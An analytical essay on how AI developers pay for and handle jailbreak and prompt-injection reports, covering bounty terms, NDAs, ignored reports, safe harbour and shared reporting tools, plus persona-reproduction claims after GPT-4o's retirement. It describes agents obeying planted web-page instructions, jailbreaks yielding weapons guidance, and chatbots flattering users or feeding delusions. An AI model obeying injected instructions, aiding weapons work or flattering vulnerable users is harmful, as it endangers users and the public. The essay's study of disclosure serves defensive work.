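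The prices suggest that a bare jailbreak may not be worth much to criminals. Trim gave the techniques away in March and tried to make money only from the product built around them. Access to the model cost very little, and the tutorial recommended other models when Claude refused. Trim is only one seller, and a universal jailbreak for a stronger model might sell for far more. Still, these prices are far below the $2.5 million that a broker once advertised for a way into Android phones. A developer has little reason to believe a finder who says criminals would pay a fortune for her jailbreak.

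Trim's business also shows how little an exclusive deal can guarantee. A buyer of stolen jewellery at least gets the jewellery, but if Trim had first sold the six techniques to Anthropic and promised to keep them secret, the company would have had no way of knowing that the tutorial was already written.

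## What AI developers pay for and on what terms

Honest buyers pay little for most jailbreaks. AI developers keep their largest rewards for ordinary software bugs. They pay for jailbreaks only on a few dangerous subjects, and they usually require the finder to sign an NDA before she starts. Someone with a different kind of finding can give it away, offer it to a broker, or email the developer and ask for a specific price. Emails of this last kind are the hardest to tell from extortion, and developers prompt some of them by leaving gaps in what their programs cover.

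### Programs and prices

OpenAI advertises the highest rewards, but they are for flaws in its software. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the finder of a critical flaw in ChatGPT or another core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and the finder of an exceptional one can earn $100,000. Bonuses for good reports and for loyalty can bring the total to $172,000. When OpenAI announced these terms in November 2026, it applied them to reports still awaiting a reward and promised to top up bounties from the previous 30 days. Back payment is sensible because finders who expect rewards to rise have a reason to delay reporting a flaw. The loyalty bonus also gives regular finders more to lose if they are banned for making a threat.

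In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a second public program for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws. It mainly concerns agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in a web page and the user's agent obeys them. OpenAI accepts reports of such attacks if they work at least half the time. It also accepts reports of ways to evade account bans and of leaks of proprietary information on how its models reason. It may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI pays for some in private campaigns that it occasionally runs on subjects such as biology.

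Anthropic accepts jailbreaks all year from finders it has approved. As of May 2026, its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the classifiers on its deployed models. Approved finders receive free access for testing and a set of harmful questions about biology. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, which Anthropic judges by an internal rubric.

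Anthropic has a channel with nearly the opposite terms for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 criticism of jailbreak disclosure. Anyone may report a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA. They may publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same flaw. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

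Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs and concentrate on conventional security flaws. Google's rules differ slightly from the others'. Longpre and colleagues found that Google accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends content violations to other channels.

0DIN, a broker owned by Mozilla, buys some of what these companies decline. In June 2026, its *Program Scope* listed four Gemini models, three models from Meta and two versions of Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, along with many models from OpenAI and Anthropic. 0DIN offered $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $15,000 for a way to extract a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Even a posted price can be misleading, as 0DIN listed a $100 reward for extracting a model's hidden instructions but marked it "N/A" beside every model named.

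| Program | Scope | Price | Entry | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Software flaws | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws, $100,000 for exceptional ones, $172,000 with bonuses | Public | Confidential until OpenAI permits publication, under its 2024 rules |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, proprietary leaks, account abuse | None given at launch | Public | No terms given at launch |
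| OpenAI biology campaigns | Jailbreaks on biological subjects | No standing price | By application, when a campaign is open | NDA |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological subjects | Up to $35,000 | By application, all year | NDA, which continues after a fix |
| Anthropic cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Unpaid | Anyone | No NDA, but the finder coordinates the publication date |
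| Google AI program | Three of four kinds of prompt attack | Nothing for jailbreaks | Closed to jailbreaks | Allows publication of flaws it accepts |
| Meta and SpaceXAI | Conventional security flaws | Nothing for jailbreaks | Closed to jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks |
| 0DIN | Flaws in many companies' models | $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, up to $15,000 for other flaws | Public | Allows publication |

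Most of these figures are maximums, and finders often get far less. When OpenAI started its first program in 2023, early rewards averaged about 6% of the maximum.

It is harder to learn what finders are paid for jailbreaks in practice. Finders in Anthropic's paid program may say that the program exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to reveal anything else about it, so a new applicant can't simply ask them what a typical jailbreak pays.

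### Findings with no paid route

The woman's chance of being paid depends on which model she tested and what she got it to do. The next table gives some examples.

| What she has found | Who might pay | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A bug that exposes other people's ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI | The flaw must be valid and new |
| A web page that hijacks ChatGPT's agent | OpenAI | The attack must work at least half the time |
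| A universal jailbreak of Claude on biology | Anthropic | It must accept her, and she must sign an NDA |
| The same jailbreak on ChatGPT | OpenAI | A suitable private campaign must be open |
| A cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | Possibly 0DIN | Anthropic accepts the report but doesn't pay |
| A jailbreak of Gemini or Grok | Possibly 0DIN | The developer's own program excludes it |
| Words that make ChatGPT write rude reviews | Probably nobody | OpenAI gives rude language as an example of what it excludes |
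| A transcript of a model flattering its user | Probably nobody | No program in the first table lists a price for it |

Nobody pays for rude reviews, which does little harm. A jailbreak on biological or chemical weapons is different, because the finder may have no safe way to give it directly to a developer, even for free. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, this happens to anyone who is not accepted into a bounty program or who refuses its NDA. The finder can't responsibly post the jailbreak either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to approach people they knew on the right teams, which an ordinary user can't do.

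She may also worry about her own position, because developers' usage policies forbid seeking harmful answers, and a safe harbour written for software security may not cover jailbreaks if the policy excludes them.

If someone who has found a jailbreak asks for money and the developer has posted no price, she usually has no claim of right. The developer receives an uninvited message from a stranger who holds something dangerous and has named a figure. The message need not contain a threat, but the developer has left her to invent both the procedure and the price. A developer could easily publish a sentence saying where to send a jailbreak and whether it ever pays for one.

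According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on a black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid channel. Trim's low prices suggest that such sales may not bring in much. Still, a finder whom Anthropic turns away can get at most $1,000 from 0DIN for a jailbreak that might have earned $35,000 in Anthropic's program, and she may feel that Anthropic owes her the difference.

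### NDAs as pressure from the developer

A developer whose bounty requires an NDA is paying for silence as well as the report, but it states its terms before the finder does any work. This is fairer than DJI's treatment of Finisterre, who saw the terms only after he had done the work. By Nozick's test, the bounty is also an offer rather than a threat, because someone who declines to join is no worse off than before she applied.

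That defence is weaker for a finder who already has a serious jailbreak when she applies. If the bounty program is the only reliable way to report it to the right team, she must either accept lasting secrecy or leave the flaw unfixed. The developer hasn't threatened her, but it decides which reporting channels to offer and has provided only one that is reliable.

Anthropic's terms forbid a researcher to disclose jailbreaks outside the program without its consent, "even resolved ones". Suppose she submits a jailbreak in March, and Anthropic fixes it in April and pays her $4,000. Five years later, she still needs permission to describe it at a conference. If Anthropic instead decides that the answers the jailbreak produced were too vague and pays her nothing, she may want to challenge that decision. But she would need Anthropic's consent to show the jailbreak and the test questions to an independent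 biologist for a second opinion. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish the data she submitted.

Anthropic runs the program through HackerOne, whose mediators can help most easily when a company has published what it pays for each type of flaw. Anthropic has published a maximum but kept the grading rubric private, so a finder who receives $4,000 can't tell whether that was the correct amount.

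OpenAI's biology program has similar terms, which state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that neither company clearly allows a finder to warn other developers about a jailbreak that also works on their models. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' products might report it to one and hesitate to tell the other four for fear of being sued.

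Critics argue that AI developers have adopted a damaged version of the security field's practice. Under the older norm, a finder accepted an embargo of a few months but could still share the flaw privately with others it affected. The critics quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, on the spread of NDAs in software bounties. She asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when the finder may not be paid. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on Hacker News complained that signing an NDA would silence them and leave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One was very interested in the subject but said an NDA was a lot to ask.

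Those comments suggest that developers miss some reports and can't easily tell, because a finder who reads the NDA and closes the page leaves no record of what she might have reported. The comments don't show how many skilled people stay away, since people with complaints are more likely to post.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's other main complaint is that developers grade the flaws in their own models. A company that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor, and doing so saves it money on the bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no count of reports that developers graded too low, and a company also has a reason to grade accurately, since it needs to know which flaws to fix first. But nobody outside the company can check how these motives affect the grades when both the rubric and the results are private.

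Public disputes show only part of the problem. Anthropic may well have been right to reject Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, but it was applying its own definition of a jailbreak to its own product.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that uses a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies, looked at bounties and disclosure in its Summer 2026 index. It gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that indicates "little external input" among other weaknesses. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. These grades cover much more than bounty terms, but they are consistent with the complaint about self-grading.

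### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. A working jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons is dangerous to publish, and so are the model's answers. The danger may remain after a fix, because a reworded version might get through or the original might still work on another company's model. If the test questions leaked, a developer could no longer use them as a fair test. Details of the classifiers could help attackers.

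Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept most of this. They would let NDAs cover harmful answers and full prompts, but they want a finder to be able to describe her work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period, and to notify governments and other affected developers at any time. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether she may say, for example, that she found a severe universal jailbreak in March and that the company took six weeks to fix it. Such a statement gives an attacker little help. It could embarrass the developer, but that is a much weaker reason for permanent secrecy than the risk of helping attackers.

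They also want developers to publish a rubric clear enough for an expert to apply, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. If a developer worries that a detailed rubric for biological weapons would tell attackers which details matter most, it could publish the general criteria and show the sensitive parts only to the expert hearing the appeal.

Comparing Anthropic's two channels helps show how much secrecy is necessary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company is more open about cyber jailbreaks because it came under outside pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown, not because the risk is smaller. The timing supports them. There is also a technical reason to treat the subjects differently, since people can patch software against a known attack but can't patch the human body against a pathogen. That could justify keeping biological prompts secret for longer. It doesn't explain why a finder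 may freely warn other developers about a cyber jailbreak but not about a biological one.

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, which has some merit as an argument against paying for them. A bounty works best when each report leads to a separate repair. If one repair takes months of retraining, the company could meanwhile pay for hundreds of variations on a problem it already knows about. Research by Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. At $35,000 each, a hundred would cost $3.5 million. A developer can limit the expense by paying only for new methods, as Anthropic does, though it then has to decide what counts as new.

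The same finding weakens the case for paying for silence. If one person can assemble dozens of universal jailbreaks from public techniques, others can too, and an NDA with that person does little to stop them.

Google's argument also gives no reason to refuse unpaid reports. Google relies on feedback tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and pressing it brings no acknowledgement. Another is a form for reporting unlawful content, and Google warns that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer and have no place to explain a method that works on hundreds of questions.

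### Unanswered reports

SpaceXAI asks people to report model problems by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak, with screenshots and redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, so he had no way of knowing whether the company had read the report or acted on it.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December, summarises a complaint about a report that a developer had apparently dealt with. A researcher who had worked with CERT/CC's parent institute found seven ways to jailbreak AI models, two of which worked on Claude. He told Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, he tried one of them again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He says that Anthropic did not answer his reports about this.

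The researcher is almost certainly Dave Kuszmar, because CERT/CC credits him with reporting a jailbreak of the same name, one of two it published in April 2025. AInauten names him as the author of an earlier article in IEEE Spectrum about flaws across the industry.

This is one man's account, reported second-hand, and CERT/CC's notice can't confirm or refute it because Anthropic gave CERT/CC no statement. The mismatch could also be innocent if Anthropic blocked the prompts on the models it offered at the time and they worked again on a later model. In that case, "resolved" was true when the company wrote it but no longer true when he checked. A company could avoid this confusion by telling the finder which models it tested and when, and by running old jailbreaks against each new model before release.

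A finder in Anthropic's paid program who made the same discovery would need the company's consent to discuss it, because the NDA covers resolved jailbreaks. Secrecy after a fix can also hide that the fix has failed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some silence may be deliberate. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, but later backed away from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. Overwork or a badly run inbox would look the same from outside. Ignoring reports would also be a poor legal strategy, because the finder keeps a copy of her email and a court might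 judge a company harshly for never opening it.

Some reports go well. Willison quotes researchers who had found a way to recover hidden reasoning from several companies' models. All the providers acknowledged the report, and afterwards the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. People whose reports go well have less reason to write an angry article, so published complaints aren't a reliable measure of how often developers fail to answer. Developers could provide one by publishing how many reports they receive and how long they take to reply.

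### Legal and technical safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and others proposed that AI developers make two promises to people who test models in good faith. A developer would not sue them for research that follows its disclosure rules (the legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (the technical safe harbour).

The technical promise matters because honest testing of a jailbreak looks much like misuse. A person who asks a chatbot fifty forbidden questions may automatically lose her account before she has written her report, and then she can't finish her tests or check the fix. The proposal would let an independent body, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance, and would give people a proper way to appeal a suspension. Vetting in advance suits professionals, but an ordinary user who stumbles on a jailbreak won't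 have applied for it, so she would depend on the appeal.

A developer might worry that criminals will claim to be researchers when caught. It can limit the protection to people who report promptly, keep dangerous answers private and make no threats, since a criminal would find these conditions inconvenient. A finder who demands $50,000 by Friday would lose the protection, as she would under OpenAI's 2024 rules.

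No developer can promise immunity from the criminal law. The problem is most serious with material that is illegal to possess whatever the reason, such as sexual images of children. A finder who saves such an image as evidence of a flaw may commit a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the twelve reporting systems they examined included any guidance on this.

The follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), added standard report forms and a shared system for sending a report to everyone it concerns. One developer's safe harbour is of limited use to a finder whose jailbreak works on five companies' models, because the other four have not offered her one.

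### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a working version of the shared form. Longpre and colleagues built it after people who had found flaws in several companies' models asked them where to send their reports. These finders often had to fill in several forms, each with different questions. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had 53. Of the twelve reporting systems, three let the finder stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations.

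Most of the forms also identified the model only by name, but a developer has to know which version the finder used and whether she reached it through the website, a programming interface or another firm's product. A developer that tests the wrong version may honestly conclude that the jailbreak doesn't work.

A finder using FLARE-AI first states what kind of problem she has, then sees only the questions that apply. Six fields are required. She can then download the report and send it herself, or have the system send it to several developers and coordinators at once. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the system can send reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process.

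A finder who hopes to be paid gives up most of her bargaining power by sending a complete report to several recipients, but she also makes her intentions much clearer. No single developer can buy her silence, and if she later asks about a reward, refusing her leaves nobody worse off. However, a bounty program with an NDA may not pay for a jailbreak she has already shared. Developers could remove that conflict by stating that a report through FLARE-AI doesn't disqualify the finder from a bounty.

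FLARE-AI does not itself grade reports or pay for them. Its developers consulted staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which should make those companies more willing to use it, but it can't make any company respond.

### An independent intake body

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an organisation that would accept jailbreak reports all year, check who the finders are, and grade each report against a common rubric with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant parts of government at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay her from a fund that developers contribute to, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

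When several developers share a flaw, each has reason to wait for another to buy it. A common fund would solve this problem. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company could contribute $7,000 to a $35,000 reward, and all five would receive the details. The finder would not have to negotiate with any of them. An independent grader would also ease Arrow's problem, because it could inspect the jailbreak before payment and would not save money by rejecting it.

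The body would need careful design because it would hold unpatched jailbreaks for the world's most capable models and depend on money from the companies it graded. An employee could also steal from it, as one at HackerOne did in 2022. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a professional interest in the subject, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers. Their experience qualifies them to describe the problems, but somebody else should probably help decide who runs the body.

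Developers may object most strongly to notifying the government immediately. After the Fable 5 shutdown, they have reason to fear that officials will act on a report before anyone has checked it. If the body waited for its specialists to grade the jailbreak, officials would get a more reliable report, but a dangerous flaw might stay open for days without their knowledge. The body could compromise by sending reports immediately only when a first check suggests severe harm, and sending the others later, with their grades. Developers and the government would have to agree on the threshold for severe harm before the first urgent report arrived.

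## Behavioural findings and persona reproductions

An independent grader can check a jailbreak by seeing whether the model gave an answer it should have refused. Behavioural findings and persona reproductions are harder to check and therefore harder to price. They don't bypass a safeguard, the model's answers vary by chance, and the finder may sincerely believe she has found something when she hasn't. She may also want money for several reasons, some unrelated to any flaw.

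There is no known public case of someone demanding payment from a developer over a persona, though some may exist, since developers have little reason to publicise such emails. The nearest evidence comes from the protests over GPT-4o, an OpenAI model to which many users had grown attached. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and used an AI model to sort them by what they asked for. Of the 27,560 posts that made a definite claim, 11,613 asked OpenAI to keep or restore GPT-4o, while 311 (1.13%) asked for compensation or some other specific remedy. Wu had not yet checked this sorting against human coders, but modest errors would not close so large a gap.

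### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when GPT-5 came out, restored it for paying users within days after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement about two weeks ahead and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That could be about 100,000 people, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

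*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that many users saw GPT-4o as a unique individual with a stable "soul". One compared using its replacement to meeting a new person. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) cried all morning after GPT-4o's first removal.

Some users tried to build their own versions, and others offered replacements to the public. Product Hunt's *Lazarus AI Chat* (2026) advertises a service as "GPT-4o resurrected", offering the "same model you loved" with unlimited memory. The service launched three days before the retirement.

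That promise was plausible at the time, because OpenAI still let outside programmers use GPT-4o through its API. But the name had referred to several different models. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on sycophancy* that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training. Wu notes that the version closest to the one in ChatGPT became unavailable through the API on 17 February, after which the newest fixed version available dated from November 2024. A service relying on the API could then offer a version of GPT-4o, but not the one its customers had last talked to.

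Users also can't be sure from memory what they have lost. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Some of the chats they remember from that autumn may therefore have been partly with a different model.

OpenAI could not recreate the personality exactly by training a new model either. The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated* summarises an explanation by an OpenAI employee known as Roon. Training involves random choices, so two runs on identical data produce models that behave slightly differently. Roon was not neutral about GPT-4o and had publicly hoped that it would die soon, but his explanation applies to training in general.

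It also applies only to retraining. A developer that has kept a model's weights can run the original again. So a finder whose prompt reproduces GPT-4o's manner is offering OpenAI an imitation of a model it already owns and chose to withdraw.

### Prompts and documents that people give away

Finders who try to sell a persona prompt also have to compete with free ones. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, belonging to people who believed they had "awakened" a persona in ChatGPT. She found that they exchanged "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a certain type of persona, and "spores", collections of information meant to let one particular persona continue elsewhere. They posted both for anyone to use, along with guides to making them.

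Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model and found that they worked "about half of the time". She alone judged whether they worked, and she did not report trying an ordinary prompt for comparison. She suspected that almost any model will produce such a persona if the user tries to get one. If so, a seed that works half the time may add little to what the user could get by asking.

Richard Weiss had better evidence for his discovery, a long document about Claude Opus 4.5's intended character that he got Anthropic's model to produce in late 2025. Models often invent such things, so he generated the text ten more times. It came out the same each time except for one missing parenthesis (Weiss, quoted in Willison, 2025, *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*). A model improvising some 10,000 words would almost certainly have varied them.

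Weiss published the text for free. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that it was "based on a real document" used in training, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'*. Willison (2026) reported in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic released the full document the following month for anyone to use.

If Weiss had asked Anthropic for money instead, he would have been selling the company its own document, so it would mainly have been paying for his silence. His case was also unusually easy to check, because Anthropic could compare his version with the original. There is no original to compare against when a character has emerged over months of private chats.

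### Testing a persona claim

A finder can still test whether her prompt does anything. The user from the first section, who says that her prompt brings back her grumpy lighthouse keeper, needs to know how often the character appears without it. Models play characters readily, and a plain request for a grumpy lighthouse keeper might produce much the same character.

That plain request is her control. Before starting, she writes down what counts as success, for example that the keeper must complain about the gulls, refuse to be cheered up and never use an exclamation mark. She runs each prompt 20 times on the same version of the model, starting a new chat each time. She also turns off memory, because ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations and might reproduce the keeper from those.

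Suppose the first finder's prompt succeeds in 9 of 20 trials and the plain request in 7 of 20. A second finder, who claims to have revived a cheerful beekeeper persona, runs the same kind of test, and his prompt succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, against 3 of 20 for the plain request. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value for each result, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two prompts were equally good.

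| Character | Special prompt | Plain request | p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse keeper | 9 of 20 | 7 of 20 | About 0.75 | No evidence that the prompt helps |
| Beekeeper | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 | About 0.0001 | A real effect |

The test works like writing the keeper's 40 results, 16 of them successes, on cards, then shuffling them and dealing two piles of 20. Each pile gets eight successes in only about 25% of deals. All other deals are at least as uneven as nine and seven, so the p-value is 0.75. With the beekeeper's 19 successes, a split at least as uneven as 16 and 3 would come up about once in 11,000 deals.

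The first result does not prove that the keeper's prompt is useless. If the prompt raised the success rate from 35% to 45%, the finder would need roughly 400 trials of each prompt to have a good chance of detecting the difference. But she is making the claim, so it is up to her to support it, and 9 successes in 20 would have looked impressive to anyone who hadn't tried the plain request.

A finder who tries many prompts can also get a pass by luck. If she tests 20 useless prompts, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. She should test her best prompt again on new trials and report only the new results.

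### Blind scoring

The finder shouldn't score the transcripts if she knows which prompt produced each one. She misses the keeper, so she will tend to recognise him in any ambiguous grumble that follows her own prompt. After OpenAI restored GPT-4o in 2025, one user in the forum thread *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't* thought it was GPT-5 pretending to be the old model, while another replied that it felt the same as before.

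For blind scoring, one person removes the prompts from the 40 transcripts, shuffles them and gives them to a scorer, who applies the written criteria without knowing which transcripts are which. A second scorer can do the same separately, and if the two often disagree, the criteria are too vague.

The scoring method needs a control too. *Persona self replication experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which an AI model playing a persona saw pairs of answers to 50 questions and had to pick its own. When both answers came from the same model with the same instructions, it picked the one labelled as its own 52% of the time, close to chance, which showed that the procedure did not favour either answer.

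In a different comparison, the same judge picked its own answer only 22% of the time when the other answer came from an ordinary model given the same persona instructions. It could tell the two apart but usually mistook the imitation for the original. A devoted user might make the same mistake, since an exaggerated imitation of the lighthouse keeper can seem more in character than the original.

### What users notice and what they call it

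Controlled tests can also show that a user has noticed a real change but described it wrongly. Many #keep4o protesters thought newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, gave GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models the same 14 scripted conversations with troubled or lonely users, five times each. An automated system scored the 2,100 replies out of 10 on six qualities.

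| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Below 0.001 |

The empathy scores did not differ significantly overall, and the newer models scored slightly higher in the mental-health conversations. They were better at detecting that someone was in danger but more likely to give advice they should have left to a professional. Keeman and Keeman suggest that users felt this change and called it a loss of empathy.

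That explanation is plausible but unproven. The scores came from an AI judge that nobody had yet compared with human clinicians, and Michael Keeman founded the company that makes the scoring system. The scripted users also could not respond to the model, so the test may have missed qualities that appear only in a real exchange.

In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 out of 10 for noticing the crisis in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. This was the most important result for a developer, and the protesters had not complained about it. A finder who reported the difference, with the scripts and scores, would give staff a safety finding they could check, which is much more useful than a report that the new model feels cold.

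### Real effects that do no harm

A low p-value shows that a prompt changes the model's behaviour, but not whether the change matters. The beekeeper's prompt clearly works, but it only gets a chatbot to talk happily about bees, and chatbots are supposed to play characters on request.

The beekeeper would become a safety concern if he did something the model ordinarily wouldn't, such as telling users to stop taking their medication. The finder could test that in the same way, by comparing how often the model gives such advice with and without the persona. Her report would then be about dangerous advice, and its severity would depend on the advice rather than on how faithfully she had reproduced the character.

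Learning about even a harmless quirk can be useful to a developer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a verbal tic to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI had rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happened to contain the tic. It then trained on some of the model's answers, which strengthened the tic and spread it beyond that personality. The tic did little damage, but it showed that a reward meant for one setting can affect others. A developer might reasonably thank, or even hire, someone who reported such a tic without treating it as a security flaw.

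### Four grounds for asking for money

The lighthouse keeper's friend might write to the developer: "My prompt revives him. I spent 300 hours on it, he belongs to me, and you trained your new model on our chats. I want $20,000." Her email combines several grounds for payment, and a developer that answers only one will seem to be avoiding the others.

| Ground | What she would need to show | Who can answer it |
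|---|---|---|
| She found a safety flaw | A harmful behaviour that occurs more often than in a control | A bounty program, if its scope includes the behaviour |
| She did useful work | An agreement to pay for it | Whoever made the agreement |
| She owns the character or the chats | A use of her property that the terms don't allow | The developer's lawyers or a court |
| The developer trained on her data | That she did not validly consent | A data-protection regulator or a court |

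A bounty can address only the first. Her email doesn't report a flaw, and most programs would exclude this kind of finding anyway, as described in the previous section.

She isn't owed money just for spending 300 hours on the work, because nobody asked her to do it. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, allow the company to use feedback "without compensation to you", so it can probably use her method without paying her if she sends it as feedback. A developer that wants more of her work can offer her a contract for future tests.

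Under the same terms, and as far as the law permits, a user keeps her rights in what she types and owns what the model writes back. OpenAI transfers to her whatever rights it has in those replies, "if any". She can therefore keep her conversations with the keeper and may be able to publish them as a book. But OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output, and it keeps all rights in the service, including the model that played the keeper.

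She would have a better argument if she had invented the keeper in detail and OpenAI had then sold him as its own character. That dispute would be about copying her writing, and she could take it to a lawyer whether or not her prompt revives him.

Under the terms, OpenAI also does not promise to offer its services forever, but it commits to at least 30 days' notice of changes that "materially adversely impact" a user. It gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o. A European subscriber who depended on the model may have an arguable complaint if these terms applied to her at the time.

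The protesters prepared for that kind of claim by publishing the *#keep4o EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* in March 2026. It explains in three languages how to complain under the EU's rules on digital services and includes template emails. A subscriber who threatens to go to a consumer authority unless she gets a refund is in much the same position as the buyer with the faulty product in *Jackson*, though her refund would be far less than $20,000.

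The fourth ground concerns every user whose chats a developer has used for training. *GPT's Users Demand Compensation for Model Training Contributions*, a petition to OpenAI, calls for a royalty fund and for ownership of users' "cognitive contribution". Despite the word "demand", it contains no threat of consequences if OpenAI declines.

OpenAI lets European users opt out of training, so someone who left the setting alone has a weak claim under the contract. Whether such consent is good enough is a separate question. A US *Class Action Complaint* (2023) accused OpenAI of taking users' data beyond what they had reasonably agreed to and argued that its disclosures were not conspicuous. If a court or regulator agreed, the remedy would presumably cover everyone affected, whereas paying one persistent emailer would not settle the question for anyone else.

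### Distressed and deluded claimants

Some people who report discoveries are unwell, and a chatbot may have encouraged them. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) describes a Wisconsin man with no previous diagnosis of mental illness who spent more than 60 days in hospital and blames ChatGPT in a lawsuit against OpenAI. If his account is right, he was not lying about his discovery. A developer that treats every false claim as attempted fraud will misjudge people like him.

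A California lawsuit contains an example of such correspondence. In *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026), the plaintiff describes a former boyfriend who became convinced in 2025 that he had used ChatGPT to invent a cure for sleep apnea. The exhibits are one side's evidence, but they include his emails to OpenAI. When she urged him to get an outside opinion, he replied that the same chatbot had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

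In August 2025 OpenAI closed his account for activity involving mass-casualty weapons. It rejected his appeal, then reversed the decision a day later and apologised for a mistake. He wrote that he was still locked out of his paid plan. A support agent advised him to check that he was using the right account and asked for a screen recording.

He replied with a long, frantic email, begging for a phone call and calling the matter one of life or death. He wrote that he could make a public video about it, either alone or with OpenAI. "That is not a threat," he added, saying he was only stating his options.

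He wanted to talk to someone and to have his subscription fixed, and he named no price. OpenAI had already admitted closing his account in error. A hurried reader might see the video as a threat to OpenAI's reputation, but the email contained a small, ordinary complaint, and a template about logging in answered it poorly.

Paying someone in his position to stop writing would probably make things worse. He would take the money as proof from the company he most wanted to convince that his discovery was real. If the payment came with an NDA, he might also feel unable to talk about it with relatives or a doctor, who could help him more than OpenAI's support staff could.

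A legal threat would have been no better a response to him. He already feared for his life because he believed his work would make a huge industry obsolete, and a stern letter from a company's lawyers would have fitted that belief. It would also have accused him of extortion, which he probably had not committed.

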